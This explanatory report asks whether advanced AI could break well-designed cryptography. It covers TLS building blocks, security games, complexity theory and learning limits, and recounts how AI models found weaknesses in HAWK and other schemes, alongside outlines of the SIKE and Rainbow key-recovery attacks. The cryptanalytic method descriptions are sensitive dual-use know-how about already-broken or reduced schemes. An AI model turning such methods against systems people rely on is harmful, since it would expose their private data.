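# Whether advanced AI could break well-designed modern cryptography

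## What it means to break a cipher

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret, detect tampering and confirm who sent a message. Online banking, email, messaging apps and software updates all depend on it. Its basic building blocks, called primitives, rest on problems that appear to need an impossible amount of computation to solve. Nobody has proved that they do, so a person or an AI system might still find a shortcut.

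ABC News' *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption* (2026) reported that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published four papers describing a theoretical method, found by its unreleased models, for attacking problems used in encryption. Two days later, three US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these posed no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. These statements can all be true because "breaking" a cipher can mean anything from reducing the computation needed for an attack that remains impossible in practice to reading somebody's email.

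### The parts of a secure web connection

When a browser opens a secure page, it uses a protocol called TLS (Transport Layer Security). Rescorla's *RFC 9846*, the current TLS standard, assumes that an attacker controls the entire network and can read, alter or invent any message.

The browser and the server start with no shared secret, so they have to create one while that attacker watches, a step called key exchange. In the elliptic-curve version, the browser picks a secret number a and sends aG, where G is a fixed public point on a curve and aG means G added to itself a times under the curve's own addition rule. The server picks a secret number b and sends bG. Each side multiplies the point it received by its own secret number, and both get abG. An eavesdropper sees aG and bG, but nobody knows an easier way to get abG from those than recovering a or b.

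A large quantum computer could recover them, so newer connections run a second exchange beside the first. *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Westerbaan and Stebila, 2026) defines a hybrid scheme that combines the curve X25519 with ML-KEM, a scheme built on lattices (described below). In ML-KEM, the browser sends a public key, and the server uses it to seal a random secret that only the browser's private key can open. The session's keys depend on the secrets from both exchanges, so an attacker must break both schemes.

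A hash function then turns the combined secret into working keys. Hash functions reduce an input of any length to a short fingerprint, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. TLS uses SHA-256 or SHA-384, both from the SHA-2 family. ML-KEM uses SHA-3, a newer family with a different internal design.

At this point the browser shares a secret with another party but doesn't know whether that party is the site or an attacker. To prove its identity, the server sends a certificate that ties a public key to the site's name, then signs the whole conversation so far with the matching private key. It usually signs with RSA or one of two elliptic-curve schemes, ECDSA and EdDSA. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key should be able to produce it.

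A symmetric cipher encrypts the page itself, using the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The course notes *Modern Cryptography · Module 13* list five permitted pairings of cipher and hash, of which AES-128 with SHA-256 is the most common. ChaCha20 suits devices that lack AES hardware. Each cipher also produces an authentication tag that reveals any change to the data in transit.

AES, ChaCha and the hash functions make up symmetric cryptography. Key exchange and signatures belong to public-key cryptography, which uses a private key and a matching public one. A symmetric cipher can be an almost arbitrary sequence of substitutions and shuffles, as long as the key can reverse it, but a public-key scheme needs an exact mathematical relation between its two keys, which an attacker can study. Breaks also differ in their consequences, since forged signatures let an attacker impersonate a site, while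 a broken key exchange or cipher lets the attacker read the traffic.

### Security games

Cryptographers define a break as a win in a game with fixed rules. In the standard game for encryption, a challenger picks a secret random key, and the attacker may request encryptions of any messages. The attacker then submits two messages of equal length. The challenger encrypts one of them, chosen by a secret coin flip, and the attacker must identify which. Guessing wins half the time, so an attacker who does noticeably better has broken the scheme, even without recovering any of the text of a real message. In a stricter version, the attacker may also request decryptions of any ciphertext except the one the challenger produced from the pair. In other games, the attacker wins by finding the key, forging a message that passes as genuine, or finding two inputs with the same hash.

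These rules let a computer check some claims about AI. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gives language models 191 tasks of this kind against published schemes. The model submits an attack program, which then runs against newly generated secrets. In the coin-flip games, the program must win at least 17 of 20 rounds, which random guessing does about 0.1% of the time.

Cryptographers deliberately give the attacker in these games more power than a real one would have. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one line of attacks on a weakened form of AES assumes that the victim will encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which no server will ever do. Designers still want their schemes to withstand attacks under these conditions, because a scheme that does has a margin of safety against real attackers.

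### Bits of security

A scheme has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2^n basic operations. AES with a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible keys, roughly 340 trillion trillion trillion. The obvious attack is to try them all. Even at a trillion keys a second, one machine would need about 11 billion billion years.

| Operations | One machine | A million machines |
|---|---|---|
| 2^38 | 0.3 seconds | under a microsecond |
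| 2^64 | 7 months | 18 seconds |
| 2^90 | 39 million years | 39 years |
| 2^128 | 11 billion billion years | 11 trillion years |

The last figure is nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Faster hardware makes little difference, because a computer a thousand times faster lowers the exponent in 2^128 by only about ten. Even an AI that helped design much better chips would therefore need a better algorithm to break a 128-bit key, rather than trying keys one by one.

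Key length and bits of security are often different numbers. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret primes, and anyone who factors that product can compute the private key. Known factoring methods are so much faster than guessing that a 2,048-bit RSA key gives only about 112 bits of security. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) reported that in September 2026 an engineer at Anthropic factored a 270-digit number with Claude's help. The result came from organising computing power, not from a new algorithm. The product in a 2,048-bit key has 617 digits.

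Theorists usually ask how the number of steps in an attack grows as keys get longer. They consider an attack fast if the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the key length (polynomial growth), and slow if it grows exponentially. The user of a scheme cares about the number of steps at one particular key size, and the two measures can give opposite answers. An algorithm that took n^20 steps would be polynomial, yet for n = 2,048 it would take 2^220 steps, far more than 2^128. Algorithms that outperform others only on inputs much larger than any in use are called galactic algorithms.

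In July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that Claude had found on HAWK, a candidate in a signature competition run by NIST, the US standards institute. The attack cut the expected work of recovering a key at the smallest size, HAWK-256, from 2^64 to 2^38. The work still grows exponentially with key size, and HAWK's larger keys remain impractical to attack, but the designers would have to double the key size to restore the security they had claimed.

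### Grades of break

An academic break is an attack that needs less computation than the designers claimed any attack would, but still too much to carry out in practice. Fluri and colleagues give the example of an attack that takes 2^90 operations against a scheme claimed to have 128-bit security. Such an attack disproves the designers' claim but harms no users. It can also be a warning, because later attacks may build on it.

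Researchers also attack weakened versions of ciphers. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds, and an attack on fewer rounds is called a reduced-round attack. The work required rises steeply with each added round. According to Fluri and colleagues, the best published attacks take about 2^16 operations for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven. Only the first two are feasible to run. The security margin is the number of rounds between the strongest version anyone has attacked and the version in use, which is three for AES-128. For LEA, a lightweight cipher with 24 rounds, Anthropic reported a practical break of 13 rounds that takes under an hour on a desktop computer but does not break the full cipher.

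A practical break at full strength means running the attack against the real scheme at its real parameters. One such attack broke SIKE, a former candidate for post-quantum key exchange, in about an hour on a laptop.

Anthropic's November papers rank low on this scale. The company described its main finding as a method that in theory solves some of the problems underlying two new US-backed standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, judged that the work "falls far short" of breaking the standards, according to Geo News' *Anthropic's AI advances raise fears over future of online encryption* (2026).

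### Where the flaw sits

An attacker can read encrypted traffic without breaking the underlying mathematics. The flaw may be in the primitive, in the protocol that combines primitives, or in the code that implements them.

Protocol flaws arise from combining sound components badly. TLS, for instance, lets two parties start from a secret they already share. Rescorla warns that if they derive this secret from a password, an attacker who observes the handshake can test password guesses against it until one matches, without breaking AES or SHA-256.

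In the tests by Fluri and colleagues, five AI models between them broke 14 full-strength schemes for which the researchers knew of no qualifying practical attack at the start. Ten of the 14 fell to code flaws, which are programming mistakes, in the sample code. One example was a pointer error in the hash function Twister that skipped parts of the message. Two more schemes had gaps in their specifications, so a programmer could follow them faithfully and still build something insecure. Only two, SpoC and KINDI, had a flaw in the design itself, so a count of 14 broken ciphers would overstate the number of broken designs by a factor of seven.

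A bug in one library leaves the others safe, and a programmer can patch it, but a break of a primitive affects every system built on it at once, including those with the algorithm fixed in hardware.

### What "well-designed" means

In this report, a well-designed primitive has a fully public design in which the key is the only secret. Experts have tried openly for years to break it, and its designers chose conservative parameters, with more rounds or longer keys than the known attacks require. AES, SHA-2, SHA-3 and ChaCha meet this standard comfortably. ML-KEM and its companion signature scheme ML-DSA are public and much studied, but younger.

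Much of the scrutiny comes from NIST's competitions, in which cryptographers submit designs and attack one another's over several rounds, and NIST standardises what survives. This process works fairly well. Of the 47 NIST candidates that Fluri and colleagues list as practically broken, 46 went no further than the second round, and the other, SIKE, reached the fourth. But HAWK had come through two rounds and two years of expert review when Claude found its weakness in about 60 hours of work. Long survival is good evidence that a design can withstand the kinds of attackers who have tried so far, but weaker evidence that it can withstand a new kind.

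### Lattices

ML-KEM, ML-DSA and HAWK are all based on lattices. In two dimensions, the dots at the crossings of an endless sheet of squared paper form a lattice. Two arrows describe it completely, because whole-number steps along them reach every dot. The short arrows (1,0) and (0,1) work, and so do the long, nearly parallel arrows (5,7) and (7,10), since ten of the first minus seven of the second is (1,0). Someone who has only the long arrows and wants a short one must find multipliers like 10 and −7. This is easy in two dimensions, but in several hundred the known attacks are far too slow to run. ML-KEM uses a closely related problem in which, roughly, it publishes a point slightly off one of the dots and the attacker has to find the dot.

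A structured lattice has extra symmetry, which saves space. A plain table of 768 by 768 would hold 589,824 numbers. The version of ML-KEM common on the web uses nine lists of 256, or 2,304 numbers, and fills in the rest by shifting each list along one place at a time and flipping the sign of the number that drops off the end. An attacker might be able to exploit the same regularity. The attack on HAWK used a symmetry of its lattice that nobody had exploited before, though it does not carry over to other lattice schemes. Anthropic wrote that its November results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", as Matishak and Martin reported.

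### Traffic recorded today

A break can expose data that was encrypted years earlier. An attacker who stores a connection today, including its key exchange, can work out its keys in ten years if somebody has broken the key exchange by then. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this practice "Harvest Now, Decrypt Later" in *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), and stated in a December press release (2026) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information for this purpose. The practice threatens information that may still matter when the method arrives, such as medical records and diplomatic cables, but not one-time login codes.

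Signatures are less exposed, since forging one in 2036 doesn't let anyone impersonate a bank in 2026. The risk is to devices that will still accept an old signature scheme years from now. The NSA singles out signatures on firmware, the software built into hardware, because some devices can't change their signature algorithm after purchase.

### Two ways AI could succeed

One approach is to train a neural network on a cipher's inputs and outputs so that it might detect statistical patterns too faint for people to notice. The network then serves as the attacker in the security game. Fluri and colleagues trace this line of work to a 2019 study by Gohr, who trained a network to recognise faint structure in the output of Speck, a small block cipher. A good cipher, however, should behave as a pseudorandom function, meaning that no efficient algorithm without the key can tell its output from random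 data. Because a neural network is an efficient algorithm, even a larger one trained on more data will find no usable pattern if the cipher meets this design goal.

The other approach is to study the design and the literature as a mathematician would, look for structure that everyone has missed, and turn it into a new algorithm. Claude worked this way on HAWK, and did not need a large collection of intercepted signatures to learn from. Once the AI has found the algorithm, anyone with a copy can run it as an ordinary program, without any AI. This approach also has a limit, because no AI, however intelligent, can find a fast algorithm if none exists. Nobody knows whether one exists for the primitives in use.

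## What theory proves about learners and attackers, and what it assumes

Cryptographers can prove that no efficient learner, including a neural network, can predict the output of a sound cipher. The proof assumes that the cipher is sound, and nobody has proved this for any cipher with a short, reusable key.

### Pseudorandom functions

A truly random function can be pictured as a table with a row for every possible 128-bit input, where each row holds the results of 128 coin tosses. Seeing a million rows reveals nothing about any other row. The table would hold 2^135 bits, far too many to store, so AES replaces it with a short public algorithm and a key, which is 128 bits long in the smallest version.

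*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) defines when such a stand-in is good enough. It describes a family of functions in which a key of k bits selects one function, and anyone who has the key can compute that function quickly. No algorithm whose running time is polynomial in k can tell a randomly selected member of the family from a truly random function, even if it can request outputs for inputs it chooses. A member of such a family is called a pseudorandom function.

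The paper also recasts the definition as an exam. A student asks for the function's value at as many inputs as time allows, then names a new input. The examiner shows the function's value at that input and a random string, in random order. If the function is pseudorandom, the student can't pick out the true value noticeably more than half the time, let alone compute it. The paper opens with an older challenge of this kind from Alan Turing, who programmed a Manchester computer to return one sixteen-figure number when given another, and defied anyone to predict its replies to "untried values".

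### From learner to attacker

The argument against learning has three premises:

1. Under a random secret key, the cipher is a pseudorandom function.
2. The learner is efficient, so training and prediction together take polynomial time.
3. Anyone can turn a learner that predicts new outputs better than chance into an efficient test that tells the cipher from a random function.

If all three hold, no learner can succeed, because its success would supply a test that cannot exist.

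A tester can use the learner to test whether a sealed box contains the cipher with a random key or a truly random function. The tester runs the learner and answers all its queries from the box. It then picks an input that the learner has not queried, has the learner predict the first bit of the output, and checks the prediction against the box. If the prediction is right, the tester declares that the box contains the cipher.

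Suppose the learner predicts the cipher's bits with 60% accuracy. Against a random function it can manage only 50%, because each bit it has to predict is a fresh coin toss. A tester that declares "cipher" whenever the learner is right will therefore do so 60% of the time for the cipher and 50% of the time for a random function. The difference, 0.1, is the tester's advantage. Repeating the test makes the verdict nearly certain. Over 1,000 new inputs, the learner gets about 600 right against the cipher and about 500 against a random function, and chance moves these totals by only about 16. Detecting an edge of ε takes roughly 1/ε² trials, so an edge of one in a million would show after about a trillion predictions.

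(AES differs from a random function in one respect, since it never gives two inputs the same output. An observer needs about 2^64 blocks under one key to notice.)

The conversion doesn't depend on how the learner works. The learner could be a neural network of any size, or a language model that has read the AES specification and every paper about it. Networks have found patterns in weakened ciphers, but those results don't contradict the theorem, because a cipher is not pseudorandom if an efficient network can find a pattern in it.

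### The eavesdropper as a student

Modern learning theory has been linked to codebreaking since it began. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), Valiant asked which concepts a machine can learn in a polynomial number of steps. In the model that grew out of this work, a learner sees examples of an unknown function and must, with high probability, produce a rule that is nearly always right on further examples from the same source. Kharitonov recounts in *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning* (1993) that Valiant also saw that if pseudorandom functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every function that a small circuit computes.

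Kearns and Valiant, in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, first presented in 1989, found much simpler functions that are hard to learn. Anyone can use a public encryption key to make unlimited examples of ciphertexts with their correct decryptions. If an efficient learner could learn to decrypt from these examples, it would break the system. The decryption function of a secure public-key system therefore can't be learned efficiently, no matter how many correct examples are available.

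The student fails even though there is a compact rule to learn, since the owner of the private key decrypts with a small, fast program. Kearns and Valiant proved that an efficient learner for any of three simple classes of function would break RSA. One class is shallow circuits of threshold units, a simplified kind of neural network. A network may therefore be able to express the decryption rule even though no efficient training method can find it. The result holds whatever form the learner's answer takes, and even if the learner does only slightly better than guessing.

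These proofs used unusual distributions of examples, chosen with cryptography in mind, so a learner might do better on ordinary data. Kharitonov largely addressed this weakness by proving that simple formulas are hard to learn even when the inputs are uniformly random and the learner may also query inputs of its choice. The proof assumes that products of two primes of a certain form are hard to factor. If someone found a fast way to factor them, the theorem would still be true, but it would no longer rule out any learner.

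### One-way functions

All of this assumes, at a minimum, that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large random primes is a candidate, since computers do it quickly but no known classical algorithm efficiently recovers the primes from the product.

Goldreich and colleagues showed how to build a pseudorandom function from any one-way function. An earlier theorem provides a generator that stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, for example from 128 bits to 256. To evaluate the new function, the user feeds the key into the generator and keeps the left half of the result if the first bit of the input is 0, or the right half if it is 1. The user then feeds that half back into the generator and repeats this for each remaining input bit. The last half kept is the output. For a 128-bit input,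 the possible paths form a tree with 2^128 leaves, and each evaluation follows only one path.

The construction also hides structure. In RSA, for example, someone who has decrypted two ciphertexts can decrypt their product by multiplying the two plaintexts. No efficient observer can find such a relation among the tree's outputs.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. P is the class of problems that algorithms can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions they can check in polynomial time. Inverting an easily computed function f is an NP problem, because anyone can check a proposed x by computing f(x). If P equalled NP, every such function would be easy to invert, so none would be one-way.

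A proof that P differs from NP would still not be enough for cryptography. It would guarantee only that every efficient algorithm fails on some inputs, and those might be so rare that nobody ever encounters one. Cryptography needs problems that are hard on average, and a way to produce them together with their solutions, because the legitimate user has to hold the answer. In *Open questions*, a set of MIT lecture notes, Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai (2025) note that almost any complicated function somebody makes up seems hard to invert, yet they see no prospect of proving this for even one.

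### Five possible worlds

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, sorted the possibilities into five worlds and illustrated them with a schoolteacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Carl Friedrich Gauss. Grouse needs a problem that Gauss can't solve but whose answer Grouse can show the class.

| World | What is true there | Encryption with a short shared key | Agreeing on a key in public |
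|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly so | No | No |
| Heuristica | Hard NP problems exist, but are hard to find | No | No |
| Pessiland | NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | No | No |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public key agreement is impossible | Yes | No |
| Cryptomania | Public key agreement is possible | Yes | Yes |

Impagliazzo notes that a computer in Algorithmica could reconstruct any secret code from a small number of matching plain and encrypted messages. Even in Pessiland, where many problems are hard, a general method can learn how an unknown program behaves by watching its inputs and outputs. Köbler and Lindner's *On distribution-specific learning with membership queries versus pseudorandom generation* proves that a weak kind of pseudorandom function exists if and only if no efficient algorithm can learn Boolean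 circuits from chosen queries on uniformly random inputs. Symmetric cryptography is therefore possible exactly when this kind of learning is hard.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In* (2022), Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass studied the task of finding the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. Secure cryptography cannot exist if this task is easy on average, and one-way functions exist if it is hard on average. The task is a way of measuring how much hidden regularity the string contains, which is close to what people hope a very good pattern-finder could do.

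Minicrypt is the world we would be in if AI broke public-key encryption for good. Two people who had met and shared a short key could still talk privately. People could still sign messages, since signatures need only one-way functions, and NIST has standardised a scheme, SLH-DSA, that relies on hash functions alone. But a browser could no longer set up a secret key with a site it had never contacted. In Minicrypt, some secure cipher is guaranteed to exist, but AES might not be secure.

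Ralph Merkle found a partial substitute for key exchange that uses only a hash function. Alice picks n random numbers between 1 and n² and sends Bob their hashes, and Bob does the same. They probably have a number in common, which becomes their secret. An eavesdropper has to try about n² numbers to find it. With n at 2^40, Alice and Bob would each send about 35 terabytes, and the eavesdropper would still need only 2^80 steps. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai note that no scheme that treats the hash function as a black box can do better, though one that used the function's inner workings might.

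Impagliazzo thought the real world was closest to Cryptomania but called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995, every trusted public-key scheme depended on the hardness of factoring or discrete logarithms. Newer schemes rely on lattice problems, whose hardness is also unproved. In *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, Pimpale (2026) similarly argues that public-key encryption depends on shaky mathematical assumptions that AI might break.

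Two of Impagliazzo's simplifications matter for AI. He ignored the size of exponents, so an algorithm that took n^100 steps would count as fast even though it would be too slow to run in practice. He also assumed that people in each world know every algorithm that exists in it. In reality, we may live in Algorithmica without having found the algorithm that proves it. AI cannot change which world we live in, but it could find out sooner which one it is.

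### Where an AI mathematician would attack

The definition of a pseudorandom function covers every efficient algorithm, including any that an AI might discover by reasoning, so the theorem about learners applies to those algorithms too. If an AI found an efficient attack on a particular cipher, it would show that the cipher was never pseudorandom and that the theorem therefore does not apply to it.

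Public-key schemes offer a similar target. Their security proofs are usually reductions, which show how to convert any attack on the scheme into a fast solution to some mathematical problem. If the reduction is correct, an attacker must solve that problem to break the scheme, but the reduction does not prove that the problem is hard. That is an assumption, and such assumptions sometimes fail, as the one behind SIKE did.

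Published reductions can also contain mistakes. Fluri and colleagues report that Claude Mythos 5 attacked KINDI, a discarded NIST candidate, by observing how the receiver reacted to manipulated ciphertexts. The attack succeeded because KINDI's security theorem was false, and it exposed an error in the published proof.

An attack can also exist without anyone knowing it. SHA-256 accepts far more inputs than it has outputs, so some pairs of inputs must share a hash. A two-line program that prints such a pair therefore exists, and it would run in an instant. SHA-256 is safe only because nobody knows a pair to put in the program. Limits on running time do not account for this kind of ignorance, which is the kind AI is most likely to reduce.

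### One fixed cipher

Most of the theorems above describe what happens as keys grow. Kharitonov states that every claim involving the size parameter n holds only "for all n sufficiently large". The distinction between polynomial and exponential time therefore does not apply to a single cipher like AES, which has only three key sizes. Even trying every 128-bit key takes at most 2^128 steps, which is a fixed number.

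The conversion from learner to tester still works at a fixed size. The tester runs the learner and makes a few extra queries, so a learner for AES that needed little computation would give an attack on AES that needed little more. If nothing beats guessing keys, a training run of 2^90 operations has a chance of about 2^-38, or one in 275 billion, of finding the right 128-bit key.

No theorem proves that guessing keys is the best attack on a cipher such as AES. The tree construction does not help, because AES is not built that way. A tree would need 128 calls to the generator for every block, which is too slow for everyday use. Even a cipher that did use the tree would have a weaker guarantee than its generator, because the standard proof loses a factor equal to the number of input bits times the number of queries. For 128-bit inputs and 2^30 queries, that factor is 2^37, so a generator with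 128 bits of security would guarantee only about 91 bits for the cipher. Confidence in AES comes from the failure of attacks on it, and the theorems add little.

### Attackers who ignore structure

Theorists can prove a limit on attackers that use generic algorithms, without assuming that any problem is hard. An eavesdropper on an elliptic-curve key exchange sees the points G and xG, and finding the secret number x from them is called the discrete logarithm problem. A generic algorithm can add and subtract points but doesn't use their coordinates.

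Nechaev first proved a limit for attackers who could only combine elements and check whether two were equal. *Lower Bounds for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems* (Shoup, 1997) extended it to a more realistic class of attackers. In Shoup's model, every point has a random label. The attacker starts with the labels of G and xG, and can give any two labels to an oracle, which returns the label of their sum or difference. Because the labels are ordinary strings, the attacker can also sort and search them.

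In the proof, every label the attacker obtains stands for a point (c + dx)G, where the attacker knows c and d but not x. As long as the labels all differ, they are random strings, so the attacker learns something useful only when two different expressions, say c + dx and c′ + d′x, produce the same label. The attacker can then solve for x. If the group has a prime number p of elements, at most one value of x makes a given pair of expressions equal, so the chance that the pair matches is at most 1/p. After q steps there are about q²/2 pairs, so the attacker's chance of success is at most about q²/p.

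Common curves have p near 2^256. An attacker who takes 2^80 steps has about a 2^160/2^256, or 2^-96, chance of success. The attacker needs about 2^128 steps to have a good chance. The bound counts only additions and subtractions of points and does not limit any other computation, so it applies to an attacker of unlimited intelligence.

Known attacks reach this limit. If p were a million, any x could be written as 1,000i + j, with i and j both below 1,000. An attacker could make a table of the points jG, then repeatedly subtract 1,000G from xG until the result appeared in the table. That takes at most about 2,000 steps instead of a million. If the number of elements is not prime, an attacker can work on its prime factors separately, so p in the bound becomes the largest factor. For this reason, designers choose curves whose number of elements has a large prime factor.

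### Random oracles and ideal ciphers

Cryptographers use similar models for symmetric primitives. The random-oracle model replaces a hash function with a truly random function that everyone can query but nobody can inspect. The ideal-cipher model replaces a block cipher with a separate random shuffling of the possible blocks for each key. Limits are again easy to prove in these models. Finding two inputs with the same 256-bit hash takes about 2^128 queries, and finding a 128-bit key takes about 2^128 trials.

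Attackers can study the public code of real primitives. By this reasoning, MD5, an old hash function with 128-bit outputs, should resist collisions up to about 2^64 queries, but a laptop can now find one in seconds. SHA-256 also departs from the model in a small way. Given the hash of a secret key followed by a message, and their combined length, anyone can compute the hash of a longer input that begins with the same key and message. A random oracle would not allow this, so using such a hash as an authentication tag is secure in the model but forgeable in practice. Protocols such as TLS avoid the problem by using HMAC, which applies the hash twice.

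Theorists have also constructed artificial problems that are hard in these models but easy for every real function or group. Corrigan-Gibbs, Henzinger and Wu (2026) conclude in *The Structured Generic-Group Model* that a generic lower bound should be read as "any fast algorithm must be non-generic".

### What structure can give an attacker

Such algorithms exist for a close relative of the elliptic-curve problem. The older form of key exchange uses powers of a number g modulo a large prime, and the attacker must find x from the remainder of g^x. The group elements are whole numbers, which factor into primes. A family of attacks called index calculus uses these factorizations, which are not available to algorithms in Shoup's model.

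For example, suppose the prime is 101, g is 2, and the attacker wants the x for which 2^x leaves remainder 83 when divided by 101. The remainders repeat every 100 exponents, so the attacker can work with exponents modulo 100.

1. The attacker computes powers of 2 and keeps those whose remainders have only small prime factors. 2^7 leaves 27, which is 3 × 3 × 3, and 2^28 leaves 80, which is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 5.
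2. Each of these gives an equation for the exponents of the small primes. Three times the exponent of 3 must equal 7 modulo 100, so that exponent is 69. The exponent of 5 is 28 − 4, or 24.
3. The attacker multiplies 83 by powers of 2 until the remainder also splits into small primes. 83 × 2^4 leaves 15, which is 3 × 5. So x + 4 = 69 + 24, and x is 89.

With large primes, most numbers don't split into small factors, so the attacker needs many attempts and a large system of equations. The method still scales far better than any generic attack, and more elaborate versions scale better still. A key exchange of this type therefore needs a prime of about 3,072 bits for 128 bits of security, while a good elliptic curve needs only 256 bits.

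Nobody knows how to do the same on a well-chosen curve. A point is a pair of coordinates that satisfies an equation, and the rule for adding points mixes the coordinates thoroughly. There is no known equivalent of the small primes, which would be a modest set of simple points that an attacker could quickly combine to make a useful share of the others. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues note that generic algorithms are still the best known for many standard curves.

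On some curves, though, a map called a pairing converts the problem into one in a finite field, a number system like the remainders modulo a prime, where index calculus applies. The attack is practical if that field is small enough. On others, the number of points equals the prime that defines the coordinates, and an attacker can reduce the discrete logarithm to little more than a division. These weak curves obey the same addition laws as strong ones, so Shoup's bound on generic attacks applies equally to both. Standards bodies have to exclude weak curves by checking for each known shortcut, so a curve that passes could still have one that nobody has found.

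Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues have narrowed down what a new shortcut would need. Their model lets the attacker use part of the group's structure, such as the ability to multiply and factor small integers. If this structure involves a fraction δ of the elements in a group of prime order p, an attack that takes q steps succeeds with probability at most about q²/p + δq. For p near 2^256, an attack that takes 2^80 steps would need structure in roughly one element in 2^80, which is still 2^176 elements. A trick that works for a few special points is therefore useless against a random key. The result covers basic index calculus but not yet the number field sieve, the fastest known method modulo large primes, so it does not cover every kind of structure that an AI might find.

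To beat 2^128 steps on a standard curve, an AI would have to find exploitable structure in the coordinates or in something else the protocol reveals. SIKE, which also used elliptic curves, was broken because its public keys contained extra points that helped the attacker.

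## Public-key schemes that fell to ordinary computers

### SIKE

SIKE relied on the difficulty of finding a secret isogeny between two elliptic curves. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that respects the rule for adding points. Simple isogenies link the curves into a network. Bob starts from a public curve, follows a secret path through the network and publishes the curve where it ends. In SIKEp434, the smallest version submitted to NIST, the path is 137 simple isogenies long, with about three choices for each. An attacker has to find the path given the curves at its two ends. The best general method searches from both ends until the searches meet. According to *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), the number of steps this takes is roughly the fourth root of p, the prime that sets the size of the network. For SIKEp434, that is about 2^108 steps.

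Alice has a secret route too, and she and Bob reach the same junction if each repeats their own route from the other's end point. The directions only make sense relative to marked points on the starting curve, so Bob also publishes two extra points that show where his secret map sends Alice's marks, and Alice does the same for him. Sutherland (2022) writes in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* that these points had "always been a concern".

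In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru worked out how to recover the key from the extra points. They used a theorem about surfaces, which are like elliptic curves with one more dimension. Ernst Kani had published it in 1997, fourteen years before anyone proposed SIDH, the key exchange behind SIKE. An attacker can glue two elliptic curves into a surface and then walk from surface to surface, much as Bob walks from curve to curve. Hardly any of these surfaces will separate back into two curves. By Sutherland's figures, the share is about 10 in p, where p has 131 digits. But by Kani's theorem, the walk ends at a surface that does separate if a map of the right size connects the two original curves and the gluing matches that map.

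The extra points show how to do the gluing, so the attacker can test guesses about Bob's route. The attacker guesses the first step or two, takes the walk that the guess implies, and checks whether a number computed at the end is zero. If it is, the surface has separated and the guess was almost certainly right, so the attacker moves on to the next steps. Bob's secret has 3^137 possible values, but by Sutherland's count the attacker needs only about 300 walks to find it.

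The program recovered a SIKEp434 key in 62 minutes on one processor core, and a key at the highest security level in 20 hours 37 minutes, according to 小貫's lecture slides *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について* (2022). SIKE had advanced to the fourth round of NIST's process less than four weeks earlier.

A second group found a similar attack independently, though one member had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project. Their paper, *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, shows that in favourable cases one walk is enough to recover the whole secret route. The first attack was fastest because SIKE's starting curve had a known symmetry, so designers might have hoped to save the scheme by choosing a different curve. Within weeks, Damien Robert had removed the need for that symmetry.

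Other isogeny schemes survived because the attack requires knowing where the secret map sends the extra points. The key exchange CSIDH and the signature scheme SQIsign don't reveal this. Nobody knows a fast way to find an isogeny between two curves given only the curves themselves, and the slides by 小貫 mark this problem as not attacked. Newer versions of SQIsign even use Kani's theorem to run faster.

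### Rainbow

Ding and Schmidt proposed the signature scheme Rainbow in 2005. Like SIKE, it was meant to withstand quantum computers. Rainbow was one of three signature finalists in the same NIST process when Beullens published an attack on it in early 2022, in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*.

A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations. The version that Beullens attacked has 64 equations in 96 unknowns, over a number system with 16 elements. The message determines the values that the equations must produce, and any solution is a valid signature. Checking a signature is easy, but solving a random system of this size appears to be very hard.

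The signer's trapdoor comes from an older scheme called Oil and Vinegar. The unknowns are divided into two groups, "oil" and "vinegar", and no equation multiplies one oil unknown by another. Once the signer picks random values for the vinegar unknowns, the equations become linear and easy to solve. The signer hides the two groups by mixing all the unknowns together before publishing the equations. Rainbow makes the scheme more efficient by stacking two such layers and using the solution of the first to supply values for the second.

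The second layer also created a weakness. Rainbow's unknowns form a 96-dimensional space containing a secret 32-dimensional subspace on which every equation gives zero. For any vector x, anyone can use the public equations P to compute the linear map that sends y to P(x+y) − P(x) − P(y). Because of the layers, this map sends the secret subspace into another 32-dimensional space. On the secret subspace, the map is therefore a random 32-by-32 matrix, and about one such matrix in 15 sends some nonzero vector to zero.

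Beullens's attack picks x at random and assumes that a secret vector then satisfies 64 linear equations as well as the quadratic ones. The attacker can use the linear equations to eliminate most of the unknowns, leaving 63 quadratic equations in 31 unknowns. Solving them took 3 hours 32 minutes on an eight-core laptop. About one attempt in 15 succeeds, so the whole attack takes 53 hours on average. A single secret vector is enough to remove a layer, and an attack that Kipnis and Shamir published in 1998 quickly breaks what remains.

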